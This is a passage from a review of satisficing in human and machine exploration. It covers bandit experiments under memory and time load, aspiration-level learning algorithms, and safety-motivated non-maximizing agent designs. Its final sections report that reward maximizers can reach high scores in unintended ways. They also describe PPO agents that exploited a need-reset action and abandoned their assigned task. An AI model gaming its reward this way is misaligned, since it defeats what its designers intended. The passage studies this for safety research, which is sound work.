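Simon expected people to satisfice because they lack the knowledge and computing power to optimize. Someone who compares arms and seeks information has to track an estimated value and an uncertainty for each arm, which means eight numbers for four arms and sixteen for eight. The foraging model needs only one value and a threshold, however many arms there are. If limited memory and attention are why people satisfice, they should explore less and rely more on a threshold as the number of options or the load on memory or attention grows.

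Some earlier results fit this prediction. Comparison models did best in the ticket task, which kept past results on the screen. In the card task of *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks*, which did not keep them on the screen, a simple threshold model did well, and the model's advantage grew with the number of arms. But the two tasks differ in many other ways, so a better test would vary the load on memory and attention within one task.

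### More options, or no record of past payoffs

In *Humans adaptively resolve the explore-exploit dilemma under cognitive constraints*, Brown, Hallquist and colleagues (2022) gave 95 students a bandit task drawn as a pie. The pie had four or eight segments, and each paid a nickel with a fixed probability between 0.35 and 0.65. In half the blocks, dots on the screen recorded every past outcome, and in the other half students had to remember them. The computer dictated the first four or eight choices, and students then made 30 free choices. The analysis used the first free choice, as in the Horizon task.

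In half the blocks, the forced choices left some segments untried. The table shows what students chose next in those blocks, as log odds. The first column compares their choices with chance when the load was lightest (four segments, outcomes shown). The other two show how each kind of load changed those choices. Brown and colleagues call an effect significant if at least 97.5% of the estimated distribution lies on one side of zero, and weak if 85% to 97.4% does.

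| Segment chosen | Lightest load, against chance | Change with outcomes hidden | Change with eight segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried, always paid | +0.48 | +0.65 (weak) | +0.46 (weak) |
| Tried, failed at least once | −1.34 | +0.14 (no clear effect) | +0.48 (weak) |
| Untried | −0.44 (weak) | −0.70 | −0.23 (no clear effect) |

Hiding the outcomes roughly halved the odds of choosing an untried segment. Students didn't become more random overall, because they also more often chose segments that had always produced a reward. Brown and colleagues conclude that people anticipate the strain and explore less to protect what they already know.

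Students may also have explored less because they forgot which segments they hadn't tried, rather than because they decided to explore less. When the outcomes were on the screen, they avoided failed segments much more than untried ones. When the outcomes were hidden, they chose both at rates about equally far below chance (−1.2 and −1.1, adding the table's figures). We would expect this from people who remember one segment that gave a reward and can't tell the rest apart. Someone who stored a single value, as the foraging model does, would also behave this way.

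Brown and colleagues also fitted a model that scores each segment by its estimated value, its uncertainty and whether it was the last one chosen:

score = β × mean + ω × variance + τ × (1 if chosen last, −1 if not)

With the lightest load, ω was 2.48, so students favored uncertain segments once the model had accounted for value. ω fell significantly, by 3.92, with eight segments. It fell by 2.80 with hidden outcomes, but the evidence for that drop was weak. The table shows the reverse pattern, with a clear drop in exploration only when the outcomes were hidden.

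The disagreement may come partly from how the table sorts choices. Brown and colleagues treat choosing a segment that has failed at least once as a sign of random exploration. With four segments, the computer sampled none more than twice, so a segment that had failed had paid at most half the time. With eight, it sampled one segment three times, and a segment that has paid twice in three tries is sensible to exploit. Some of the apparent random exploration in the eight-segment pie may therefore be a preference for familiar, fairly good segments, which appears in the model as a lower ω.

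To find out how much exploration would have earned the most, Brown and colleagues simulated learners with different values of ω and τ. Learners with the lowest ω and the highest τ in the range tested earned the most on average, even though some got stuck on a segment that was good but not the best. These learners avoided uncertainty and repeated their choices. Even with the lightest load, students chose untried segments more often than these learners did.

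By this standard, the students explored too much when the task was easy, and load brought them closer to the value-maximizing learner. One would not expect this if limited resources were forcing people to give up reward. However, the standard is the best of one family of models with a fixed amount of noise, not fully optimal play, and its settings were at the edge of the range. Sticking with a decent segment was also the most profitable policy in the simulations, so a student who did this could have been satisficing or maximizing.

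### Choosing in under half a second

Time pressure also makes it harder to think through each choice. In *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* (Wu, Schulz and colleagues, 2022), 99 people played 40 rounds of a four-armed bandit task, with 20 choices per round. They had unlimited time in some rounds and 400 milliseconds per choice in the others, where late choices earned nothing.

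Under time pressure, people explored less and earned less. The odds of repeating a choice were 40% higher. A fitted model with terms for value, uncertainty and perseveration showed three changes:

- The weight on value fell from 9.21 to 7.31.
- The uncertainty bonus fell from 0.26 to 0.16 points of expected payoff per point of standard deviation.
- The bonus for repeating the last choice rose from 1.58 to 1.91.

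With unlimited time, people tended to try uncertain arms around the third choice of a round. This early exploration almost disappeared under time pressure. Choosing an uncertain arm took longer, so people saved time by avoiding them. Wu and colleagues see the change as a sensible adaptation to the time limit.

Under time pressure, people's decisions to repeat a choice depended less on what it had just paid, and they became more likely to repeat a poor one. Only part of this looks like satisficing, and perseveration fits better. A lower aspiration level would make people stay after worse payoffs, but it wouldn't by itself make them less sensitive to payoffs in general. A satisficer in a hurry should also still leave an arm that pays badly, since checking one payoff against a standard is quick.

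The repetition could also be partly physical. Each arm had its own key, and pressing the same key again is probably faster than finding another. When a late response earns nothing, repeating the last choice is a reasonable way to meet the deadline. Researchers could test this by moving the arms to different keys after every choice, like moving the ticket boxes around the screen.

In other experiments, load doesn't seem to have a single effect on exploration, and the kind of load matters. According to Wu and colleagues, some studies found that people under time pressure were more eager to pick uncertain options, while others found that they repeated choices more and were less interested in uncertain options. Brown and colleagues describe a similar split when people did a separate memory task while choosing. In some cases people explored less, and in others they planned less but explored as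 much as before.

### A satisficer with a limited memory

In Liu and Halpern (2020), *Bounded Rationality in Las Vegas*, the limit on memory is explicit. Their chooser is a probabilistic finite automaton, a machine that can be in only a fixed number of states and moves between them partly by chance. All it remembers is which state it is in, so fewer states mean less memory. Its arms either pay or don't, and it tests each one against an imaginary arm that pays with probability a, the aspiration level:

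1. Start with a near the top of the scale. With 100 possible levels, the first is 0.995.
2. Play the first arm, with a counter at 0. After a success, raise the counter by 1 with probability 1 − a. After a failure, lower it by 1 with probability a.
3. If the counter reaches 20, play that arm forever. If it reaches −3, move to the next arm and reset the counter.
4. If no arm passes, lower the aspiration level by one step and test them all again.

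The counter changes only when one of the two arms, real or imaginary, would have succeeded and the other failed. If the real arm pays with probability p, the average change per play is

p × (1 − a) − (1 − p) × a = p − a

The counter therefore tends to rise when the arm is better than the aspiration level and to fall when it is worse.

The arms in the first worked example pay 80% and 60% of the time. With an aspiration level of 0.7, the better arm passes a test 80% of the time, and the worse one passes about once in 9,000 tests. With less memory, the automaton has to decide sooner. If it accepts an arm at 5 and rejects one at −1, the better arm passes only 43% of the time and the worse one 4%.

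With 50 arms, the automaton needs 50 × 100 × 23 = 115,000 states, because each state records the arm being tested, the aspiration level and the counter. Storing the current state takes 17 bits. An automaton that kept a rating from 1 to 100 for every arm would need 100 to the power of 50 states.

In simulations with 50 arms and 50,000 choices, a version of the automaton that first searched quickly for the right aspiration level ended up 0.8 percentage points below the best arm's reward probability. Thompson sampling, which needs unlimited memory, came within 0.3 points, and ε-greedy was 2.5 points short. Performance declines gradually as the automaton loses states. Cutting the number of aspiration levels from 100 to 50 widened the gap from 0.7 to 2.0 points, while raising the number to 500 narrowed the gap only to 0.65. A smaller automaton also settles sooner, so it gives up less reward before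 settling, but it settles on a worse arm.

Liu and Halpern argue that the automaton's behavior resembles several human biases:

- *Optimism.* It starts with very high expectations.
- *Negativity.* It rejects an arm at −3 but accepts one only at 20, because a wrong rejection does less harm than a wrong acceptance.
- *Attention to recent events.* It discards an arm's record when it moves on.
- *Attachment to the status quo.* After a lucky run, it may keep a poor arm forever.

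Limits on memory would then explain some behavior that looks irrational. But Liu and Halpern chose the optimism and negativity settings because these improve performance, and they did not fit the automaton to any individual's choices. The automaton would also be too slow for most experiments. At the first level, it needs about 23 plays on average to reject the 80% and 60% arms, and a game in the ticket experiment lasted 25 draws. The preliminary search is faster, at about eight plays per level.

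The automaton shows that a satisficer can do well with little memory, but not that satisficing is the best choice when memory is limited. Liu and Halpern also tested an elimination tournament, which compares real arms by playing two alternately, dropping the one with fewer successes and setting the winner against the next arm. It needs slightly fewer states (just over 100,000) and finished 0.7 points below the best arm, but it switches arms on every play. The main advantage of satisficing in this model is therefore that it requires less switching, which matters when moving between arms takes effort.

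### Repeating and switching without rewards

If switching is a burden, people should avoid it even when neither option earns a reward. Alméras, Chambon and Wyart (2026) tested this in *Competing cognitive pressures on human exploration in the absence of trade-off*. People chose between two options, one producing mostly blue shades and the other mostly orange. In one condition, they earned rewards for shades that matched a target color, as in an ordinary bandit task. In another, the shades earned nothing, and people had to say at the end which color an option mostly produced. They didn't know which option they would be asked about or when.

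When there are no rewards, the best policy is always to sample the option one is less sure about. People did this later in a sequence, but they began by sampling one option several times in a row, then the other. A model can capture this by assuming that people stay with a new option until they are about 75% sure of its color. In the last of three datasets, with 31 people, adding this initial phase improved the model's fit for about 81% of them when there were no rewards, and for 12% when every choice was rewarded. It improved the fit for 35% in a third condition, where people knew the target color from the start but earned a reward only for identifying it at the end.

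People also tended to repeat their last choice, and this tendency was about equally strong in all conditions. It can't have come from satisfaction with a payoff when there were no payoffs. A similar tendency in an ordinary bandit task is therefore weak evidence that a person finds the current arm good enough.

Alméras and colleagues suggest that people sample the same option several times in a row because switching takes effort and updating beliefs about two options at once is demanding. This is a kind of satisficing about knowledge, since people learn enough about one option before turning to the next. Satisficing about payoffs has the opposite effect, because people stay with an option once they find its payoff good enough.

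The researchers did not vary the cost of switching, so their explanation remains a conjecture. They also report that people who sampled in runs answered the final question more accurately, which would suggest that the strategy helps, but the evidence is weak. The reported z of 2.1 corresponds to a p of about 0.04, not the stated value of less than 0.004. They also estimate a 66% chance that a random person who sampled in runs would outscore a random person who didn't, but the confidence interval is 49% to 82%, which includes 50% (no difference).

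### Satisficing, or maximizing with a cost of thinking?

Simon's account predicts less exploration under load, but a maximizer who weighs the effort of thinking would also explore less. Psychologists call such a person resource-rational, meaning they make the best use of limited mental resources. Brown and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both favor this interpretation, although neither team derived what the best use would be in its task.

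In *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, Binz and Schulz (2022) derived exploration strategies from one kind of limit. They trained neural networks to earn as much as possible across many bandit games, while restricting how much information it takes to store each network. Networks with the tightest limits chose much like a noisy softmax rule. With looser limits, they resembled Thompson sampling, and those with the loosest limits also gave some weight to an uncertainty bonus. On data from 44 people in one of Gershman's two-armed tasks, the networks had a BIC of 5,563, compared with 6,159 for his regression model (lower is better), and they described 32 people best.

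The comparison didn't include a threshold model, so it doesn't show that people weren't satisficing. But it does show that scarce resources need not lead to a threshold. When Binz and Schulz limit the size of the algorithm, choices become noisier. When Liu and Halpern limit the number of memory states, both a satisficer and a comparer do well. The best strategy for a resource-rational person depends on which resource is scarce, so researchers who can choose the resource after seeing the data can explain nearly any pattern.

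The experiments therefore show that people adapt to load, but not that they satisfice. Brown and colleagues' students kept choosing segments that had given rewards, which fits either account. Wu and colleagues' participants became less responsive to payoffs, which fits satisficing poorly. Neither team fitted a threshold model, so the prediction that people rely more on a threshold under load has hardly been tested outside the foraging study.

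Changing the stakes would help to separate the two accounts. Suppose that new payoffs are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, that a person can return to the best one found so far, and that ten choices remain. Without any cost of thinking, a maximizer should stop exploring at 0.76, as in the restaurant problem. Now suppose that each point is worth one cent, and that trying something new takes mental effort the person would pay one cent to avoid. With k as the cost of that effort in points, the best threshold is

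threshold = (10 − √(10 + 18k)) / 9

At one cent per point, k is 1 and the threshold is 0.52. At ten cents per point, k falls to 0.1 and the threshold rises to 0.73. If the stakes rise and the load stays the same, a maximizer who takes effort into account should become much choosier, while a satisficer for whom 0.52 is good enough has no reason to change.

A satisficer might still want more when more money is involved, so the experiment needs a second part. Simon's aspiration level rises when good options have been easy to find. Before the main game, half the participants could play an easy game with many high payoffs, and the other half a hard one. Everyone would then learn the payoff distribution for the main game. A maximizer should ignore the earlier game, whereas a satisficer should hold out for more after an easy one. The experimenter would also need to ask people what they expect from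 an untried option, because the students in Guo and Yu's study misjudged untried options even after seeing samples from the environment.

People would also need practice at the new stakes, because deciding whether to think more takes effort itself. Even someone who takes that effort into account may settle on one simple rule and keep using it for a while. If their threshold still didn't change with the stakes after many games, but did change with how easy the earlier game had been, that would be good evidence of satisficing.

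## What can designers of learning algorithms take from human satisficing?

Computer scientists have built several learning algorithms around an aspiration level, which gives the algorithm a point at which to stop exploring. Liu and Halpern's automaton needs very little memory to use one. But no experiment has shown that people follow any of these algorithms, so a designer can't justify one by pointing to human behavior. The algorithm has to perform well and have a goal that the designer wants.

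### Risk-sensitive Satisficing

When no arm is good enough, the simplest satisficer chooses at random, even if it has tried one arm a hundred times and another only twice. Risk-sensitive Satisficing, a rule that Tamatsukuri and Takahashi analyze, takes this experience into account. The agent always chooses the arm with the highest value, where

value = share of past choices × (average payoff − aspiration level)

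Suppose arm A has paid 6 times in 10 tries and arm B has paid once in 2.

| Aspiration level | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 10/12 × (0.60 − 0.70) = −0.083 | 2/12 × (0.50 − 0.70) = −0.033 | B |
| 0.55 | 10/12 × (0.60 − 0.55) = +0.042 | 2/12 × (0.50 − 0.55) = −0.008 | A |

If the level is 0.7, both arms fall short. A's shortfall counts for more because the agent has chosen A more often, so the agent tries B even though B has the lower average. If the level is 0.55, A is good enough, and its longer record counts in its favor. The agent would stay with A even if B had given a reward in two of three tries and so had a higher average than A, 0.67, whereas the simplest satisficer would switch to B.

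The rule is named after a pattern in foraging. Animals tend to prefer reliable food sources when they expect enough food to meet their needs, and variable sources when they expect too little.

Multiplying every value by the total number of choices leaves the ranking unchanged and makes the rule easier to follow. Each arm then has a running total that changes by the payoff minus the level each time the agent chooses that arm. At a level of 0.7, the total for an arm that pays 80% of the time rises by 0.1 per choice on average, and the total for one that pays 60% of the time falls by 0.1. If the agent keeps choosing the worse arm, that arm's total therefore falls until it is below the other arm's.

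Tamatsukuri and Takahashi use this to prove that if at least one arm is good enough, the agent eventually chooses only arms that are. They also argue that if the level lies midway between the two best arms, the agent's total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it plays. Setting the level there requires knowledge of the payoffs, and without such knowledge any algorithm's regret grows indefinitely. They acknowledge that the second proof relies on approximations, so the limit they calculate may be inaccurate, but their simulations agree with it.

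The rule could also produce directed exploration in the Horizon task. Suppose the better known arm has averaged 60 points over three tries and the aspiration level is 64. Its running total is 3 × (60 − 64) = −12. The less known arm, with one try, has the same total if it paid 52 points. The agent is therefore indifferent between the arms when the less known one is 8 points behind, as the students in Wilson and colleagues' experiment were at the longer horizon.

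This match is weak evidence, because the rule can reproduce almost any preference for the less known arm if the level is chosen to fit. In other respects, the rule makes the same predictions as choosing the arm more likely to meet the level. Both predict that the preference will reverse when both arms are above the level, and neither explains random exploration.

### The level as a prior expectation

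Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, rewrite the rule to show how a goal that the agent has not yet reached can affect its choices. Adding the aspiration level to every arm's value doesn't change which arm is highest, and it turns the value into an estimate of the arm's payoff:

estimate = (1 − share) × aspiration level + share × average payoff

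In the example with a level of 0.7, the estimates are 0.617 for A and 0.667 for B. An arm the agent has never tried has an estimate equal to the level.

A Bayesian learner combines evidence with a prior, which is what it expected before seeing any evidence. The prior acts like a number of imaginary tries. Here the prior is the aspiration level, and each arm has as many imaginary tries as the agent has made of all the other arms. With 10 real tries of arm A and 2 of arm B, A has 2 imaginary tries and B has 10. In ordinary Bayesian learning, the number of imaginary tries is fixed, so Shinriki and colleagues call their version only Bayesian-like.

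The estimate for an abandoned arm therefore drifts back toward the aspiration level. They demonstrated this in a simulation with two arms that paid 20% and 80% of the time and an aspiration level of 0.6. The agent alternated between the arms for 100 choices and then chose freely. If the worse arm had paid exactly 20% of the time, its estimate would be 0.4 after those 100 choices, 0.5 after 200 in total and 0.58 after 1,000. The agent keeps the arm's whole record, but that record counts for less as the arm's share of choices shrinks.

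Two models with real forgetting, including the forgetful learner that Zhang and Yu fitted to people, also drifted to 0.6, because the researchers had set their default values to 0.6. If the aspiration level changed, abandoned arms should drift toward the new level under Risk-sensitive Satisficing, but toward the same default as before in the forgetful models. The drift should also depend on how often the agent chooses other arms, not on how much time passes.

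These results come from simulations, and Shinriki and colleagues have not fitted the rule to anyone's choices. They present the prediction about abandoned options as a hypothesis and suggest testing it by changing only the aspiration level, for example by making animals hungrier.

However, choices alone may not reveal the drift, because the running-total version of the rule produces exactly the same choices without changing an abandoned arm's total. An experimenter would therefore need to ask people what they think an abandoned arm pays, as Guo and Yu did for untried arms, or assume a noisy choice rule that depends on the size of the estimates.

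If people's estimates do drift this way, the drift would help explain why threshold models fit so well, because drift, like forgetting, would leave all the neglected arms with about the same value.

### When no arm can meet the level

An agent with an unattainable level never settles on one arm. Each choice lowers the chosen arm's running total on average, so the agent moves on to whichever arm now has the highest total. In the long run the totals stay roughly equal, so the agent chooses each arm in inverse proportion to its shortfall. If the level is 0.9 and the arms pay 80% and 60% of the time, the shortfalls are 0.1 and 0.3, and the agent chooses the better arm three times out of four.

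| Aspiration level | Better arm chosen | Payoff per 100 choices | Simplest satisficer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Always | 80 | 80 |
| 0.85 | 83% | 77 | 70 |
| 0.90 | 75% | 75 | 70 |
| 1.00 | 67% | 73 | 70 |

When the aspiration level is too high, Risk-sensitive Satisficing therefore earns more than random choice, but it keeps losing payoff for as long as the task lasts. At a level of 1, a success leaves an arm's total unchanged and a failure lowers it by 1, so the agent always picks the arm with the fewest failures. This rule is nearly the same as win-stay lose-shift and earns the same amount.

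Shinriki and colleagues tested the problem in 1,000 simulations with eight arms. With the level midway between the two best arms, their rule had less regret than SAT-UCB+, another satisficing algorithm, which uses uncertainty bonuses when no arm is good enough. With the level fixed at 1, the regret of their rule rose in a straight line. They then let the agent lower the level according to the evidence. For each arm other than the one with the best average, it calculates

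level = best average + (best average − other average) × τ / (1 − τ)

Here τ = e^(−n × D), where n is the number of times the agent has tried the other arm and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart the two averages are. The agent uses the highest of these levels, unless that is above its starting level. If two arms have averages of 0.8 and 0.6, D is about 0.105. A level that starts at 1 then falls to 0.91 after the agent has tried the worse arm 10 times, to 0.83 after 20 tries and to 0.80 after 50.

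With this adjustment, the agent had less regret than SAT-UCB+ even when its level started at 1. However, the guarantee of limited regret no longer applies, because it assumes a fixed level. The simulations also covered only arms whose chances of reward didn't change.

Simon's aspiration level falls until some option is satisfactory. The aspiration level here always stays slightly above the best arm's average, so the agent is never satisfied and stops exploring only as it becomes confident about which arm is best. This adjustment works well because it brings the agent closer to maximizing.

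Lowering the aspiration level would be a mistake if that level represented a real requirement. An animal that needs food on 90% of its trips to survive gains nothing from deciding that 80% will do. If no option meets such a requirement, the designer may prefer the system to report the failure.

### Rewarding an agent for beating its aspirations

In *The pursuit of happiness*, Rachit Dubey, Thomas Griffiths and Peter Dayan included an aspiration level in the internal reward an agent learns from. This reward can combine three parts: the payoff, the payoff minus what the agent expected, and the payoff minus a fixed aspiration level. The designer searches for the combination that leads the agent to collect the most actual payoff.

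Comparing payoffs with an aspiration level helped most when the agent had to find something. In one simulation, the agent moved around a grid of 49 squares, and a square with food gave 1 point per step. Agents that learned only from the comparison averaged 2,097 points over 2,500 steps, compared with 1,322 for agents that learned only from payoffs. With an aspiration level of 0.9, every empty square looks worse once the agent has visited it, so the agent keeps moving to new squares until it finds the food.

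The advantage was larger when the food moved every 1,250 steps, at 2,669 points against 840. Agents that learned from payoffs alone valued the old food square so highly that they were slow to leave it. Adding the agent's own expectations to the comparison raised the score to 2,846, because the agent was then even more disappointed at the old square.

A fixed level hurt the agent's performance on a larger grid where it returned to the start each time it reached the food. The agent's values for the empty starting squares became more negative with every visit, and it began to avoid the food because reaching it led back to them. In a simplified version of this grid, lowering the level by 10% halfway through raised the average score from 132 to 145. Dubey and colleagues write that this also beat the agent with expectations, but report an average of 145.15 for both.

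They then used bandit tasks with ten arms and 5,000 choices. The table below gives average total payoffs. In the first three tasks, the best arm paid 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 1.

| Task | Payoff only | Fixed aspiration level | Changing aspiration level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other arms average between −1 and 0.9 | 4,384 | 4,649 | 4,796 |
| Other arms average between 0.87 and 0.97 | 4,792 | 4,786 | 4,791 |
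| As in the first task, but arms shuffled halfway | 4,191 | 4,561 | 4,559 |
| Every arm drifts constantly | 32,220 | 30,880 | 34,609 |

In the first task, the best fixed level was 3.5, although no arm averaged more than 1. The agent was dissatisfied with every arm and simply chose the one with the highest score. Subtracting 3.5 from every payoff doesn't change the ranking of arms that the agent knows well. It only makes arms look worse once the agent has tried them. In a bandit task, the same choices would come from an agent with no aspiration level that started out valuing every arm at 3.5. (Dubey and colleagues report that the two methods are not equivalent in general.)

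Much of the gain in this task comes from exploring at the right time. The payoff-only agent chose at random 10% of the time throughout and lost about 470 points over 5,000 choices as a result. The agent with an aspiration level explored early because untried arms looked good, and it needed no random choices later. An algorithm that adds uncertainty bonuses scored even higher, at 4,876, and nobody had to find a suitable level for it.

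The fixed level was worst in the task with constant drift. The best changing level started at 1.5 and rose by 0.005 with each choice, reaching 26.5 by the end. As the level rises, the score of the arm the agent is using falls, while arms it hasn't used recently keep their older, higher scores, so the agent keeps going back to check them. People given a high target in the management experiments adapted more slowly when the payoffs changed, so they don't seem to use their targets this way.

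### Choosing a level

Designers who use these methods still have to choose the aspiration level themselves. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi's midpoint requires knowing the two best arms, and Dubey and colleagues found their levels by trying many values in the same kind of environment. Human data can't supply the level either, because a threshold fitted to someone's choices may reflect a habit of staying or switching, and even a real aspiration level would suit only the payoffs that the person was used to.

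A level can also be attainable but too close to what the arms pay. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026) gives a guarantee for the simplest satisficer in terms of satisficing regret, which counts a loss only when the chosen arm's mean is below the level. With one good arm and one bad arm, the limit is proportional to

shortfall × (1 + 1/shortfall² + 1/margin²)

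The shortfall is how far the bad arm is below the level, and the margin is how far the good arm is above it. For arms that pay 80% and 60% of the time, the upper limit on the loss is about 20 at a level of 0.7 and about 456 at 0.78. The expected losses may be smaller, but these limits show why a demanding level can lead to larger losses, because the agent needs many tries to confirm that an arm is good enough when it is only just above the level. The guarantee also covers some changes in payoffs, provided that one arm is always good enough and that the agent can identify the bad arms before any of them becomes good enough.

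A threshold may be the wrong choice if the designer wants to maximize payoff and has memory to spare. In simulations of Zid and colleagues' restless bandit, the comparison model produced a higher payoff than the threshold model. Thresholds are more attractive when memory is scarce, when switching carries a penalty, or when the designer has a real requirement to meet and gains nothing from exceeding it.

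### Limited search and limited goals

The last of these reasons differs from the others because an agent with a limited goal gains nothing from more reward once it has met that goal. An agent that stops searching early because searching takes too much time or effort would still take more reward if it could get it easily.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) uses Simon's idea in the first sense. It describes AI agents as satisficing because their information, time and computing power are limited, and proposes judging their decisions relative to those limits. This description doesn't limit what the agent is trying to achieve, so the same agent would get further toward the same goal on a faster computer.

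The human evidence mostly concerns limited search too. Bhatia and colleagues' participants opened more boxes when boxes were cheaper, and in the earlier ten-choice example a maximizer's threshold was 0.52 when searching took effort and 0.76 when it didn't. An agent designed with a fixed threshold of 0.52 would behave modestly, but one designed to follow the maximizer's reasoning would raise its threshold as searching took less effort.

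An agent that maximizes its reward may reach a high score in extreme or unintended ways if the reward leaves out something the designer cares about. For this reason, SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig, studies agents with limited goals. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) describe one such design, in which the user specifies a range of acceptable results on one or more measures. For example, an instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each gives the agent no reason to buy an eleventh.

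In the earlier example, the arms pay 80% and 60% of the time. An agent that already knows these rates can aim for any expected total from 60 to 80 over 100 choices. A satisficer with a target of at least 70 may choose the better arm anywhere from half the time to every time, so its goal still permits maximizing. If the target is 68 to 72, the agent has to choose the better arm between 40% and 60% of the time.

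Dima and colleagues' algorithm works in steps:

1. Work out which expected totals are achievable. A target of 90 has no overlap with the range from 60 to 80, so the agent learns that it is impossible before acting.
2. Consider any available action. If it would take the expected total outside the target, mix it with an action that pushes the other way.
3. Take one of these actions at random, with the probabilities that keep the expected total within the target.
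4. Pass an updated target on to the next step.

Usually many actions meet the target, so the designer can choose among them for safety. Dima and colleagues suggest favoring actions that resemble a trusted default, or that keep the agent out of situations where a malfunction could cause great disorder. They also suggest choosing partly at random, since a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. This helps only if most ways to meet the target are harmless.

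They prove that the expected total will fall within the target, but they don't show that the safety criteria prevent harm. An agent could also take large risks and still meet the target in expectation, for example by gambling between 40 and 100 to meet a target of 70, so they discuss ways to reduce the variance. The method also needs an accurate model of the environment, which a bandit player doesn't have at the start. They report that early experiments in which the agent learns instead of being given a model look promising when there is only one measure.

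An agent can also look like a satisficer while still maximizing. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1 but which believes that a very large loss is possible. After a long run of high rewards, it avoids new schemes because they might lead to that loss. When its predicted value drops below a fixed threshold, it hands control to a trusted mentor. The agent has no aspiration level, and it stays with what has worked because it expects to lose by changing.

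Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether capping an ordinary learner's reward, a seemingly simpler way to limit its goal, keeps it from exploiting that reward. His agents had three needs that grew over time, and they earned reward for relieving them. Over an episode, this reward equaled the total need at the start minus the total at the end, so it could not exceed 0.75. The agents could also earn a separate reward for a task, such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal.

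Metoyer then added an action that reset all the needs at once without helping with the task. The agents, trained with the widely used learning method PPO, solved the key-and-door task in 2 of 80 training runs with this action and in 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, they succeeded in none of 20 runs with the action and in all 20 without it.

The reward didn't favor this outcome. Metoyer calculated that in every layout he sampled, an agent that solved the task could earn more than the cap allowed an agent that failed it. The best policy was to use the reset once or twice and still solve the task. The agents did not learn this, and their behavior stayed close to random. Deducting 0.1 points for each reset restored success in every run of the key-and-door task, but with a deduction of 0.01 only 3 of 20 runs succeeded.

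These agents were still maximizers, because PPO trained them to increase the sum of the capped reward and the task reward. The result doesn't count against designs like Dima and colleagues', in which the agent has no total to maximize. But it shows that capping one part of the reward doesn't guarantee that a standard learner will do the task.
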